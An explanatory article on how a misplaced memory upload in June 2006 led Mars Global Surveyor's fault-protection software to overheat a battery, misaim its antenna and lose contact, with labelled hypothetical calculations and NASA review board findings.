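# The loss of Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 and the faulty memory upload behind it

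## Mars Global Surveyor, its operators and its built-in safeguards

Mars Global Surveyor was a NASA spacecraft that entered orbit around Mars in September 1997 and lost contact with Earth on 2 November 2006. Five months earlier, its operators had sent a correction to a stored antenna setting, but the new values went to the wrong place in the onboard computer's memory. An internal NASA review board concluded in *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) that this error led the spacecraft's automatic safety responses to overheat a battery, drain the power supply and point the antenna away from Earth. NASA ended its recovery efforts on 28 January 2007.

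### The mission and who ran it

Mars Global Surveyor replaced Mars Observer, which NASA lost in August 1993 as it approached the planet, and carried five of that orbiter's seven scientific investigations. According to NASA's Planetary Data System (2007), it left Florida on 7 November 1996 and reached Mars on 12 September 1997. Its first orbit was a long ellipse that took 45 hours. The operators shrank the orbit by aerobraking, in which drag slows the spacecraft a little each time it dips into the upper atmosphere. About three weeks in, they found a broken damper arm on one of the solar panels. They continued more gently and began mapping in March 1999, about a year late. From then on, the spacecraft circled Mars every 117.65 minutes, or roughly twelve times a day.

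NASA planned to map Mars for one Martian year, 687 days, and then relay data from landers until January 2003, but it extended the mission four times. During the third extension, a new estimate put the fuel reserve 10 kg higher, and fuel was no longer the factor that would end the mission. The fourth extension began on 27 September 2006, five weeks before the loss, with a smaller budget and staff than earlier in the mission. The spacecraft studied the planet from its upper atmosphere to its interior, and NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor* credits it with identifying water-related minerals that led to the choice of a rover landing site.

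NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, managed the mission, and Lockheed Martin Space Systems in Denver developed and operated the spacecraft, according to NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*. The team list in JPL's *People Summary* shows that JPL supplied the project manager and the people for navigation, command sequencing and antenna scheduling. Lockheed Martin supplied the specialists in flight software, power, temperature control and pointing, along with a spacecraft test laboratory. Each organisation had someone in charge of operations assurance.

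### Power and pointing

Lockheed Martin reused spare Mars Observer parts to save money and kept many of that design's backup units, according to JPL's *Spacecraft Summary*. The spacecraft's body was a box about 1.2 metres wide. Two solar arrays, each about 3.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, extended from its sides. Each array turned on a gimbal, a motorised joint, to follow the Sun as the spacecraft orbited Mars.

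Engineers call the physical end of a gimbal's travel the hard stop. The soft stop is a software limit that should halt the motor before the gimbal reaches that point. This limit is a number stored in memory, so it protects the hardware only if the number is correct.

On every orbit the spacecraft spent 36 to 41 minutes in the shadow of Mars, where its solar arrays produced no power and it ran entirely on batteries. The pre-launch mission plan, in Malin Space Science Systems' *Mission Background*, specifies two nickel-hydrogen batteries with a capacity of 20 ampere-hours each. To make them last, the planners normally limited the discharge to 27 per cent of capacity per orbit, or about 5.4 ampere-hours per battery. The arrays then had about 77 to 82 minutes of sunlight to recharge them.

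By November 2006 the spacecraft had been through this cycle about 34,000 times, relying on its two batteries to share the load. At the planners' limit, a single battery carrying the full load would lose 54 per cent of its capacity in each eclipse and have to regain it before the next one.

The main radio link ran through the high-gain antenna (HGA), a dish 1.5 metres across at the end of a two-metre boom. Two gimbals let it follow Earth while the instruments stayed pointed at Mars. The dish concentrated its signal in a narrow beam, so it could carry a lot of data but had to be pointed accurately at Earth. For emergencies, the spacecraft also had four low-gain antennas, two for receiving and two for transmitting, with wide beams and much weaker signals.

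According to NASA's Planetary Data System (1999), both low-gain transmitters were mounted on an enclosure on the dish's rim. The primary one faced the same way as the dish, and the backup faced about 160 degrees away from it. Any error in the dish's angle therefore also changed where these emergency transmitters pointed.

### Two computers and their parameters

Two identical computers ran the spacecraft. According to the mission plan, each had 128K words of RAM, which controllers on the ground could rewrite, and 20K words of PROM, which was permanent. A word is the fixed-size unit in which a computer handles its memory. The Planetary Data System's description gives the same numbers but in bytes rather than words. One computer was in control at any time, while the other ran the same software in case it had to take over.

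That software pointed the spacecraft, turned the solar arrays and the antenna, processed commands, managed battery charging, monitored temperatures and ran the safety responses. Settings for the arrays and the antenna were stored in the same memory, so one bad write could corrupt both, even though the two systems had little mechanical connection.

A stored number of this kind, such as an angle or a limit, is called a parameter, and the flight software reads it when needed. Changing a parameter changes how the spacecraft behaves without changing the program. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to preferred design practice, recommended that operators on the ground be able to alter any safety setting likely to change during a mission without modifying the software. One such parameter on Mars Global Surveyor was the angle that the HGA would take up in an emergency. The operators had to update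 this angle from time to time because Earth's direction as seen from Mars shifts over the months.

The operators had to update parameters twice, once for each of the redundant control systems. NASA's review board described the parameters of the two systems as "intended to be maintained identically", but nothing ensured that the two copies matched, and the operators could update one well before the other.

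### Contacts and commands

The operators communicated with the spacecraft through the Deep Space Network (DSN), NASA's set of large antennas in California, Spain and Australia. Many missions share the network, so each has to book time on it. The mission plan called for one ten-hour session a day during mapping, but a contact could be far shorter. The contact on 2 November 2006 was scheduled to last 13 minutes, with another about two hours later.

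During a contact, the engineers judged the state of the spacecraft from telemetry, a stream of thousands of measurements and status reports that included temperatures, voltages and switch positions. Mars had passed behind the Sun on 23 October 2006 and was still close to its greatest distance from Earth, so a radio signal took about 21 minutes to travel between them. If an engineer had seen a problem in the first second of the 13-minute contact and sent a command at once, it would have reached Mars after the contact was over, and its effect would have been visible on Earth only after another 21 minutes.

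For this reason a spacecraft does most of its work from instructions already on board. Brooks and Torgerson describe the arrangement on Mars Observer, the orbiter from which Lockheed Martin derived Mars Global Surveyor, in *Increases in Efficiency and Enhancements to the Mars Observer Non-stored Commanding Process*. The spacecraft carried out some commands on receipt. Others went up as a sequence, a list in which each command had its own execution time, and the spacecraft could run several sequences at once.

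Controllers sent Mars Global Surveyor a heavy stream of commands. SpaceRef's *Mars Global Surveyor Status Report 12 Sep 2001* (2001) lists 112 uplinks in a single week, though the team was also recovering from a fault that week. It gives a total of 5,727 command files since launch, or about three a day.

A routine command identifies an action and supplies the details, such as which device to move and to what angle. The onboard software looks up the command and carries it out. Because each command has a known form, ground software can check it before it is sent. On Mars Observer, as Brooks and Torgerson explain, programs checked every instrument command for a valid instrument, a valid operation code, correct syntax and values within set limits.

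A direct memory command works at a lower level. It consists of a memory address and the values to write there, with no mention of an antenna or an angle. The engineers' documents and the layout of the flight software show what each address is for. A syntax check is little help in catching a wrong address, since the command can still be well formed, so somebody has to look up what is stored there.

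NASA's descriptions differ on how routine the June 2006 upload was. The abstract of NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) calls it "a routine memory load command", while the April 2007 press release reported that the board wanted closer review of "non-routine changes to stored data". Both descriptions can be fair, since updating the antenna angle was a recurring task but writing directly to memory lacked the protection that ordinary commands have.

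### Fault protection and contingency mode

A distant spacecraft has to handle urgent problems by itself, using software called fault protection. NASA's *Onboard Systems*, a chapter in an introduction to space flight, gives two reasons for this. Signals take too long to travel for controllers on Earth to respond immediately, and because tracking time is limited, controllers may not know there is a problem. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives an example from Cassini, a spacecraft at Saturn. If a valve failed to close after an operation to raise the pressure in the fuel tanks, the pressure could rise to a catastrophic level before the first bad reading reached Earth.

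Small programs called monitors compare a measurement with a threshold. If the reading stays on the wrong side for long enough, the monitor requests a response, which is a prepared list of actions such as switching to a backup unit or turning the spacecraft. The monitor uses only that measurement, and its designers decide in advance how to interpret it. If the same reading can have two causes, the response may suit only one of them.

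Under JPL's 1995 guide, these responses were meant to put the spacecraft in a safe state, except during critical events such as entering orbit. The spacecraft had to be able to receive commands in that state and stay in it for a reasonable period, typically two weeks. A false alarm was not supposed to create a hazard. To keep the design manageable, the guide did not require protection against operator errors, and its minimum standard was to design for one fault at a time. The guide lists Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini as missions that had used the practice, but not Mars Global Surveyor, so it is evidence of how JPL thought about the problem rather than a specification for this spacecraft.

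Mars Global Surveyor had three protective modes. According to the mission plan, emergency mode is the mildest and deals mainly with communication problems. Contingency mode is a stronger response to problems with communications, power or pointing. Safe mode is the last resort, meant only to keep the spacecraft alive when a key component fails or the program in RAM is lost or corrupted.

Many accounts confuse safe mode with contingency mode. In its first public statement, published in SpaceRef's *NASA Loses Contact With Mars Global Surveyor*, NASA described the spacecraft as being in "safe mode", while the review board used the more exact term, contingency mode. The difference matters because the two modes' instructions and settings are stored in different kinds of memory. The designers put the safe-mode software in permanent memory, where a bad upload could not alter it. Contingency routines,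 as NASA's introduction explains, typically sit in RAM so that the ground can update them. The HGA angle for contingency mode was one of the settings the ground could change, so a bad upload could corrupt it.

Gerard Holzmann, who led JPL's Laboratory for Reliable Software, told the Caltech magazine ENGenious that this protective state, which he too called safe mode, was meant first to keep the batteries charged and second to keep a communication link with Earth. That order makes sense because a spacecraft cannot transmit without power, but if it has power it can wait for the ground to find it. Holzmann did not list temperature, but Morgan says the general-purpose response on most JPL spacecraft includes turning to a thermally safe attitude, or orientation.

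Before 2006 the protective modes had a good record on this mission. The spacecraft entered contingency mode during aerobraking in 1997, and the team used the low-gain antennas to restore normal communications. It entered the mode again in April 1999, when one of the high-gain antenna's gimbals jammed less than three weeks after the antenna was deployed; normal mapping resumed on 6 May. A problem processing star positions triggered the mode in September 2001, and the team had most of the spacecraft operating again within a week. An operator with this experience would reasonably have seen contingency mode as a nuisance that interrupted science for some days.

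In August 2006, two months after the faulty upload, the spacecraft had what the Planetary Data System calls a "safe mode event". Its record of the event notes that the obstruction that had restricted the HGA gimbal since 1999 was gone.

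## How a correction was written to the wrong memory address

The faulty upload of June 2006 was meant to correct a harmless discrepancy between the spacecraft's two redundant control systems. NASA's review board traced the discrepancy to September 2005, when operators updated the high-gain antenna's angle for contingency mode. They updated the two systems at different times and entered the angle with slightly different precision. The board called the difference "numerically inconsequential".

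A full memory readout, in which the spacecraft transmits the contents of its memory to Earth, later showed that the two copies differed. Engineers receive raw numbers, so even two nearly equal angles show up as a mismatch. The board accepted that this mismatch warranted a correction. There is a sensible case for correcting it, since engineers who leave a harmless mismatch in place have to recognise and discount it in every later comparison.

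In June 2006 the team sent the correction as a direct memory command but specified the wrong addresses, and the computer stored the values there. According to the board, this disabled the solar arrays' position limits and corrupted the high-gain antenna angle for contingency mode, the setting the team was trying to correct.

### Three accounts of the upload

The board did not publish the addresses or the values. Two people at JPL publicly described the upload, one before the board's report and one some years after.

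Cowing (2007), in *NASA Decides That A Software Error Doomed The Mars Global Surveyor Spacecraft*, published remarks that John McNamee, a deputy manager of the Mars exploration programme, made to a meeting of Mars scientists in Washington on 9 January 2007, the day before NASA announced the board. McNamee blamed a "software load" that was meant to synchronise two flight processors. He said that two addresses were incorrect and that the load had overwritten two memory addresses, but he asked his audience to treat this as preliminary. Doug McCuistion, the director of NASA's Mars programme, was even more cautious when he spoke to SpaceNews the next day. He called the upload one of several scenarios, listed a solar array fault as another, and warned that the cause might never be known.

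Gerard Holzmann gave the most specific description, in his interview with ENGenious. He said a routine update was meant to make some parameters more precise, but one update was "off by one word in the memory". According to Holzmann, the soft-stop parameter for the arrays and the Earth-pointing parameter for the antenna were next to each other, and the misplaced update corrupted both.

In all three accounts, the team sent data to the wrong place and damaged two stored items. None of them mentions a mistake in the new angle itself. The stated purposes are also consistent. McNamee described the purpose as synchronising, which is the same as removing the mismatch the board described. Holzmann described it as increasing precision, which makes sense if the team was changing the coarser copy to match the finer one, although the board did not specify which copy the team changed.

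The accounts differ on how many mistakes there were. McNamee mentioned two incorrect addresses, which could mean two separate slips. The board wrote of a "wrong memory address" in one passage and "incorrect memory addresses" in another, so its wording does not settle the number. Holzmann described a single slip of one word. Only his version explains how one upload damaged both settings, which counts in its favour. But the interview gives no source for the detail, and he put the gap before the failure at six months, while the board put it at five. The one-word slip is the most likely of these explanations, but it is not established.

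### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how a slip of one word could have both effects. CPU Shack, a hobbyist website on processors, lists the 1750A as the type in Mars Global Surveyor's main control computer. The number format comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Sixteen-Bit Computer Instruction Set Architecture* (1980), the standard that defines the 1750A. A word is 16 bits, and an ordinary number with a fractional part fills two words in a row. The first 24 bits hold a fraction and the last 8 bits hold an exponent, a power of two:

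value = fraction × 2^exponent

The exponent therefore sits at the very end of the second word.

Suppose the soft stop is 150 degrees and occupies addresses 1000 and 1001. The HGA angle comes next, at 1002 and 1003. This computer stores the angle as 40 degrees, the other stores it as 40.04, and the team wants 40.04 in both. In hexadecimal (base 16), with four digits per word, 40.04 is 5014 7A06. The command should start writing at address 1002, but it starts at 1001.

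| Address | What belongs there | Before | Correct write | Write one word early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | Soft stop, first word | 4B00 | 4B00 | 4B00 |
| 1001 | Soft stop, second word | 0008 | 0008 | 5014 |
| 1002 | HGA angle, first word | 5000 | 5014 | 7A06 |
| 1003 | HGA angle, second word | 0006 | 7A06 | 0006 |

Before the write, the soft stop was 0.5859 × 2^8, or 150 degrees. The misplaced word barely changed the fraction, but it raised the exponent from 8 to 20 (14 in hexadecimal), which moved the soft stop to about 614,410 degrees. No solar array could turn that far, so the software would never halt one.

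The HGA angle now consists of the second half of the new value followed by the second half of the old one. This equals 0.9533 × 2^6, or about 61 degrees, which is 21 degrees from the intended direction.

The processor would not reject the write, because the Air Force standard allows a two-word number to start at any address, so 1001 is as valid as 1002. The slip also overwrites exactly two addresses with the wrong contents, which matches McNamee's count.

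If the stray exponent had been negative, the soft stop would have shrunk almost to zero and the software would have halted the arrays during ordinary movements, which the engineers would probably have noticed within days. Instead, the error made the limit far too large, which would cause no trouble until an array had to be stopped.

This example is hypothetical except for the number format, which is real. It is consistent with Holzmann's account, but it is not the board's finding, and the flight software may have stored its angles in another format.

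### Five months without a symptom

After the June upload, the spacecraft kept working normally because its everyday operations did not depend on either value being correct. A soft stop matters only when an array is about to pass it. In the example, an array at 90 degrees is within the limit whether the limit is 150 degrees or 614,410. The contingency angle matters only in contingency mode, and until the spacecraft entered that mode, the HGA tracked Earth as usual.

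Dolly Perkins, who chaired the review board, also said "there wasn't any obvious thing between June and November" to lead anyone to the mistake, according to Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure*.

The "safe mode event" of August 2006 complicates this account. If the spacecraft had entered contingency mode that month, it should have used the corrupted angle and pointed its antenna away from Earth. If it entered safe mode in the strict sense, it was relying on permanent memory, which the June upload could not alter. That would explain why the team recovered it without finding the error. Alternatively, the computer in control at the time may have had an undamaged copy of the angle. The board did not discuss the August event in its preliminary report.

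The spacecraft did not use the soft stop until 2 November, when it was commanded to move its solar arrays. The fault that followed put it into contingency mode, where it also needed the angle for its high-gain antenna.

### Software defect, faulty software or human error

Journalists and NASA have described the June mistake in several ways that imply different causes. A code error is a mistake in a program's instructions, so the program does the wrong thing even with correct inputs. A data error is a wrong stored value that a sound program then uses. A command error is a wrong instruction from the ground, and a procedural error is a gap in how people prepare and check their work.

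The mission had an earlier procedural failure in 1997. According to NASA's record, the team installed new ground software a day early without adequately reviewing the consequences. The new version was incompatible with the onboard software, and the spacecraft repeated an engine burn.

The error began in June 2006 with a command that contained the wrong addresses, which produced an error in stored data. A weak procedure lay behind both mistakes. Perkins told Scientific American that nobody required the operators to double-check the information they sent or to test its effect on the spacecraft. None of the three accounts traces the error to a mistake in the program's instructions.

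"Software" nevertheless became the usual explanation. McNamee's phrase "software load" probably contributed, since engineers can use it for anything they send to a computer's memory, including a few numbers. SpaceNews turned it into "improperly coded software", and Astronomy's *Software bug downed Mars probe* (2007) blamed "errant computer code". Three months later, when the board's findings were available, Than still wrote of "faulty computer code" in *NASA: Faulty Software Doomed Mars Spacecraft* (2007). Perkins's phrase in NASA's press release, "a computer error", was also inaccurate, because the computer had carried out the command as sent.

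NASA Spinoff's *Tools Ensure Reliability of Critical Software* (2011) correctly describes an update written to the wrong address but then concludes that the mission ended "because of a software defect". The article is about CodeSonar, a tool that searches program code for mistakes without running it. The wrong addresses were in an operator's command, which was not part of the program, so readers who accepted the "software defect" label would look for the remedy in the wrong place.

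The flight software can fairly be criticized for how it handled the error, though that does not make the June upload bad code. The software accepted a limit that could not protect the array, and its power management later treated a hot battery as an overcharged one. The board counted the weak fault protection among the spacecraft's design weaknesses.

Scientific American's label, "human error", is more accurate, since people chose the addresses, but it suggests that somebody broke the rules, whereas the board found that the team had followed them. The magazine's other phrase, "data entry mistake", suggests a typing slip. That is possible, but the team could equally have miscounted or consulted an outdated list of addresses, and the board did not specify which. NASA's *Lessons Learned* gives the most accurate short description: a memory load command "sent to an incorrect address".

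The spacecraft's design made this kind of mistake possible. McCuistion called it essentially a 1980s design. Fuk Li, who managed the Mars programme at JPL, told Scientific American that operators of newer spacecraft send higher-level commands and let the onboard computer find the data.

### The Viking 1 lander

NASA had probably lost a Mars spacecraft to a misplaced upload once before. Viking Lander 1 touched down in July 1976 and was still sending pictures and weather data in 1982, but by then three of its four batteries were losing capacity. Mudgway (1983) reported in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that, after a review by battery experts, the small remaining team prepared a new charging routine that would discharge the batteries to a set voltage rather than for a set time. The Deep Space Network transmitted it on 19 November 1982. The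 lander's expected signal never came, and the project declared an emergency the next day.

The engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a protective switch. They soon realised that the new battery routine had overwritten the memory locations that held the pointing parameters for the lander's high-gain antenna. One of the two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to that antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could neither send data nor reliably receive commands.

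To work out where the antenna was pointing, the engineers entered the battery values as pointing angles in an old simulation of the lander. The simulated antenna swept across the direction of Earth only by chance, at certain times on certain days. The engineers sent commands at high power, hoping the lander would pick them up outside the main beam, and in February 1983 they began transmitting 30 commands every 20 minutes. The lander never replied, and the project gave up in March.

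Viking Lander 1 never replied, so nobody could confirm the diagnosis. The engineers also considered whether the computer had switched off or the antenna had stuck. JPL's public announcement, *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), did not mention the overwritten memory.

If Mudgway's account is right, the Viking error was of the same kind as the one in 2006. The battery routine may have been good, but a command put it where the lander kept its pointing parameters. Viking needed those parameters for every contact, so the damage showed sooner than it did in 2006. The engineers knew within a day that something was wrong, but by then they had lost the link they needed to repair it. Mars Global Surveyor's link worked for months after the June upload, and the team could have sent a correction if anyone had known one was needed.

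## How the onboard fault protection turned the error into a loss

On 2 November 2006, operators sent Mars Global Surveyor routine commands to control its temperature by turning its solar arrays slightly away from the Sun. NASA's review board traced the loss through the chain of automatic responses that followed, each of which suited the problem the software had inferred rather than the one the spacecraft had.

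### A working array treated as stuck

The June upload had disabled the soft stop, so one array kept turning until it reached its hard stop. The array could still have turned back the other way, but the fault protection detected only that it was not following commands and classified the gimbal as stuck.

Tom Thorpe, JPL's project manager for the mission, described the programmed response at a press briefing on 21 November, which Spaceflight Now reported. The software first tries the backup equipment that drives the array. If that fails, it treats the array as stuck and turns the whole spacecraft until that array faces the Sun, while the other array tracks the Sun as usual. This works well for a jammed motor because both arrays keep producing power.

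The fault protection seems to have responded in two stages. By the evening contact with Earth, the spacecraft had switched to the backup drive and the array was turning freely. The spacecraft entered contingency mode only after that contact. The board did not explain why the array then appeared to stick again, but Thorpe's briefing suggests a reason. During every eclipse, the arrays "unwind" through about 200 degrees to be ready for the Sun when it reappears. Without a working soft stop, the array could have hit the hard stop again in the next eclipse. By then the software had already used its backups, and the only step left was to turn the spacecraft.

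### A hot battery treated as a full one

The turn left one battery in direct sunlight. In the remarks that Cowing published, John McNamee said the battery's radiator pointed at the Sun. A radiator cools equipment by giving off heat to space, but in sunlight it absorbs heat instead.

The spacecraft had been in contingency mode several times before without overheating a battery. The board called this orientation "somewhat unusual", probably because it depended on the angle at which an array appeared to have stuck. None of the earlier faults described in the mission's records involved a stuck array.

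A nickel-hydrogen battery warms up if current keeps flowing into it once it is full, so a rising temperature is normally a useful sign of overcharging. Here the heat came from the Sun, but the power management software treated it as overcharging and cut off the charging current, then did so again on every later orbit. The other battery continued to charge, but not enough to supply the load the two normally shared.

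### An antenna aimed away from Earth

According to the board, the body of the spacecraft was properly oriented for communicating with Earth. This is plausible because Mars had passed behind the Sun only ten days earlier. Earth and the Sun therefore lay in nearly the same direction from Mars, and a spacecraft that turned towards one also turned roughly towards the other. But the software took the HGA's angle from the corrupted parameter, so the dish pointed away from Earth. The software could not detect the error from the spacecraft's own transmission, which does not show whether anyone is receiving it.

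Thorpe told reporters in November that the silence of the low-gain transmitter was still a puzzle. It was probably silent because the low-gain transmitters were mounted on the dish's rim, so the wrong angle turned them away from Earth too.

Gerard Holzmann of JPL described a further complication in his interview with ENGenious. In his account, the software alternated between its two priorities, power and communication:

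1. It turned the spacecraft to put the arrays in sunlight and charged the batteries.
2. The batteries heated up, so it treated them as full and stopped charging.
3. It turned to its second priority and tried to point the antenna at Earth, using the corrupted angle.
4. The batteries cooled and ran low, so it went back to charging.

Holzmann said that this cycle repeated until the batteries were empty and the spacecraft could no longer respond to commands.

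The board's preliminary report does not describe this cycle. It describes one contingency orientation, one overheated battery and charging that stopped early on each orbit, whereas Holzmann said both batteries overheated. Thorpe's briefing gives Holzmann's account some support. Thorpe said that in safe mode the spacecraft periodically changed its orientation to help a low-gain antenna receive commands, which was "not optimum for power". The cycle is therefore plausible, but the board's simpler sequence would also have emptied the batteries.

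### How long the batteries could last

A rough calculation shows why the power would have run out over hours. It uses the planners' figures of 20 ampere-hours per battery and a normal loss of up to 5.4 in each eclipse, or 10.8 for the two together. The other figures here are invented for illustration. Both batteries start full, every eclipse uses the full 10.8 ampere-hours and lasts 40 minutes, and the hot battery regains nothing in sunlight. The cooler battery regains up to 5.4 ampere-hours per orbit, its normal share. The spacecraft then loses, on each orbit:

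10.8 − 5.4 = 5.4 ampere-hours

| Eclipse | Hot battery at start (Ah) | Cooler battery at start (Ah) | Total left at end (Ah) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 20.0 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 20.0 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 18.4 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0 | 7.6 | Power runs out |

The cooler battery looks healthy for three orbits. The hot battery runs out during the fourth eclipse, and the cooler one then has to carry almost the entire load. Power fails in the seventh eclipse, 12.2 hours after the first eclipse began.

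The board estimated that the spacecraft lost all functions within five to six orbits, or ten to twelve hours. At 117.65 minutes per orbit, that is 9.8 to 11.8 hours. JPL said in an April 2007 press release that depleted batteries probably left the spacecraft unable to control its orientation within 11 hours, and Scientific American reported 10 to 12 hours. These figures all come from the board, so they don't independently confirm its estimate.

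The example gives a time slightly longer than NASA's range, but small changes in the assumptions shift it by hours. If each ten-year-old battery held only 18 ampere-hours, the power would fail after 10.4 hours. If the cooler battery could regain 7 ampere-hours per orbit, the power would last 14.3 hours. The arithmetic supports the board's account of how the spacecraft could have been lost overnight, but it is not precise enough to give the exact hour.

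### What the controllers saw

The spacecraft came out from behind Mars at 6:35 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November, beginning a 13-minute contact, according to Spaceflight Now. The telemetry contained numerous alarms. One array drive had stuck, and the spacecraft had switched to a backup motor controller and then, according to NASA's first statement in SpaceRef, to a backup circuitry connection. The telemetry also showed the array turning freely on the backup equipment. The board found no sign of immediate danger to the mission in the telemetry, and judged that the operators acted appropriately in calling in engineers at once.

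Controllers expected the next signal at 8:27 p.m., but the Deep Space Network's main receivers detected nothing. The spacecraft probably still had plenty of power then, because it had passed through only one eclipse. The team repeatedly sent commands but got no response, and on 4 November it declared a spacecraft emergency to secure long-term antenna time. If the board's estimate is right, the batteries had been empty since the morning of 3 November, so most of the recovery effort took place after the spacecraft had lost the ability to respond.

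The team could not know that, so it tried commands for several possible faults. An engineer's summary in the MGS Radio Science Team's *MGS RST Instrument Health Report HEAG324A.TXT* (2006) lists some of them. On 16 November the operators told the spacecraft, on two consecutive orbits, to switch to its second power bus, one of the circuits that distribute electricity. Over the following weekend they tried connecting the low-gain antenna first to one transmitter amplifier and then to the other. They also sent commands to turn off heaters. By 21 November they had sent more than 800 commands without receiving a reply.

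On 14 November, NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and the European Space Agency's Mars Express joined the search and tried to photograph the silent orbiter. Thorpe had told SPACE.com that Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter passed within about 100 km of Mars Global Surveyor several times a week, and that a picture would help the team decide which commands to send. The plan was to locate the spacecraft with a star camera, normally used for navigation, and then aim the high-resolution camera at it. JPL reported on 21 November that a preliminary analysis of the images had found no definite sighting.

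On 21 and 22 November the team commanded Mars Global Surveyor to transmit to Opportunity, a NASA rover on the Martian surface, but the rover received no signal. The relay radio had its own antenna, so a badly aimed dish could not by itself explain the silence. A lack of power could, and so could a failure to receive the command. NASA formally ended its recovery efforts on 28 January 2007.

### The date of the last signal

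Published accounts disagree about when the spacecraft was last heard. NASA's first statement, in SpaceRef, said receivers picked up a signal on four orbits on 5 November. The signal carried no data, but its frequency suggested the spacecraft was in safe mode. Physics Today's *Mars probe dead* (2007) accordingly dated the silence to 5 November. The board's report does not mention that signal, but says that radio science equipment recorded the spacecraft "just hours after the initial anomaly" and that the team discovered this during the following week.

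The recording and the reported signal of 5 November were probably separate events, and the evidence for the recording is better. The MGS Radio Science Team's *MGS RST Instrument Health Report HEAG320A.TXT* (2006) reports no confirmed detection since day 307 of the year (3 November) and no likely detection since day 310 (6 November). The missed contact at 8:27 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November fell on 3 November in Universal Time, the standard for such logs, so a confirmed signal on day 307 fits the board's "just hours after". The signal of 5 November would then be one of the likely but unconfirmed detections. By 21 November Spaceflight Now was saying only that it "may have been" an extremely weak carrier, a radio signal with no data on it.

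The network continued to produce tracking files for the spacecraft in mid-November, but the radio science team warned that the data in them were suspect because nobody had confirmed a signal. A file in the archive therefore does not prove that the spacecraft was transmitting.

The last data probably arrived on 2 November and the last confirmed signal on 3 November, with another possible signal two or three days later. A genuine signal on 5 November would be hard to reconcile with the board's timeline, in which the spacecraft lost all functions within twelve hours. The solar arrays might still have powered the transmitter in sunlight after the batteries failed, but these accounts contain no evidence of that.

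### What telemetry showed and what engineers reconstructed

The telemetry of 2 November showed that one array drive had stuck, that the spacecraft had switched to backups, and that the array then turned freely, but not why the drive had stuck. The later recording showed that the spacecraft was still transmitting some hours afterwards, too faintly for the main receivers. Engineers reconstructed the rest, including the contact with the hard stop, the battery's exposure to sunlight, the halted charging and the misdirected antenna, without any battery temperature or charging current readings from those last hours.

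In November the engineers favoured a mechanical explanation. Thorpe said the solar array was the one whose damper arm had broken early in the mission, but warned that the old damage might be unrelated. He also suggested that a micrometeorite might have knocked the antenna out of alignment. At first the team blamed the loss of contact on the turn towards the Sun. The board later concluded that the turn had left the spacecraft in a good position to communicate with Earth, and that the corrupted angle for the high-gain antenna had caused the loss of contact.

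In a fault analysis, a Lockheed Martin engineer eventually traced the anomaly to the June upload, which explains both the array fault and the silence. A mechanical jam in a worn-out array could explain the alarms, but Thorpe said that controllers should have been able to restore communications even in safe mode. The faint recording also fits the upload explanation, because a working transmitter on a badly aimed antenna would produce a weak signal, while a sudden and complete loss of power at the first eclipse would have produced none.

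The steps involving the battery have the least direct evidence, and NASA's descriptions of them differ. McNamee said the battery "failed", and the abstract of NASA's *Lessons Learned* says the spacecraft's attitude "fatally overheated" it. The board's report says the battery ran down because the software stopped charging it. Heat may also have damaged the battery, but the board's explanation of the loss does not depend on that. The board called the upload the "likely" cause and said both batteries were depleted "probably within 12 hours".

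### Removing one link at a time

If the board's account of the failure is right, intact array limits would almost certainly have saved the spacecraft that day. The software would have halted the array at the soft stop, the fault protection would have had nothing to respond to, and the 8:27 p.m. contact would have been routine. But the corrupted antenna angle would have stayed in memory and could have cut off communications the next time the spacecraft entered contingency mode.

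A thermally safe orientation would probably also have saved the spacecraft. JPL's press release noted that the programmed response did not check whether the orientation was thermally safe. With both batteries cool and charging, the spacecraft would still have been silent, but it would have had power, and the team would have had weeks to work out what was wrong. The commands sent in November would have gone to a spacecraft that could act on them. According to *Software problem may have caused MGS loss* (2007), McNamee said that the spacecraft could have recovered from safe mode if its radiators had pointed elsewhere. The main doubt is whether the team could have restored the link without seeing the results of its commands.

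If the antenna had been aimed correctly, the controllers would probably have learned of the hot battery at 8:27 p.m. They would then have had roughly eight to ten hours to turn the spacecraft or override the charging cutoff. Even with a 42-minute round trip for signals, and with Mars blocking the link for part of each orbit, they could have managed several exchanges before the power ran out. But they would have had to find the right remedy overnight and get enough antenna time to send it, so this rescue is less certain than one that left the spacecraft safe without their help.

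A better battery rule is the hardest change to judge. Software that also checked voltage, or counted how much charge had gone in, might have distinguished a hot battery from a full one, but the battery would still have been in sunlight. Nickel-hydrogen batteries store charge less efficiently when hot, and continued charging would have added more heat. The better rule could have kept the spacecraft working for days or longer if the Sun warmed the battery only moderately. But if the battery was literally "fatally overheated", the spacecraft would have lost it anyway, and the remaining battery would have had to carry the full load.

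## What the review board found and which checks could have caught the error

NASA's review board grouped its findings under operating procedures, spacecraft design and the management of a long mission. It found that the Mars Global Surveyor team had followed the existing procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. The board also put some of the responsibility on the team, writing that many of the contributing factors would not have occurred if the procedures had been more thorough or if the team had noticed and addressed the gaps.

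The easiest remedy, telling people to follow the rules more carefully, would not be enough, because an operator who completed every required step could still have sent the wrong address.

The board judged the spacecraft's fault protection "insufficient to handle the faults that were most likely encountered". It also found that telemetry gave engineers too little data on the cause of the initial fault. If they had been able to compare the angle at which the array stopped with the software limit, they might have found the corrupted limit much sooner, but they lost contact with the spacecraft before they could have acted on that finding.

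*NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009) ranked fault protection among the most difficult flight software to specify, design and test. It also warned about leaving out functions because operators can do the job by hand, since each such workaround is a continuing cost and raises the risk of operator error. Mars Global Surveyor fits that description, because its operators had to keep two sets of parameters identical by hand.

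The board found that NASA should have held periodic reviews during the long mission to check that the parameters still suited the spacecraft's condition. Nobody had assessed the risks of normal staff turnover. Training was excellent for some positions, but the mission did not apply that standard to all of them.

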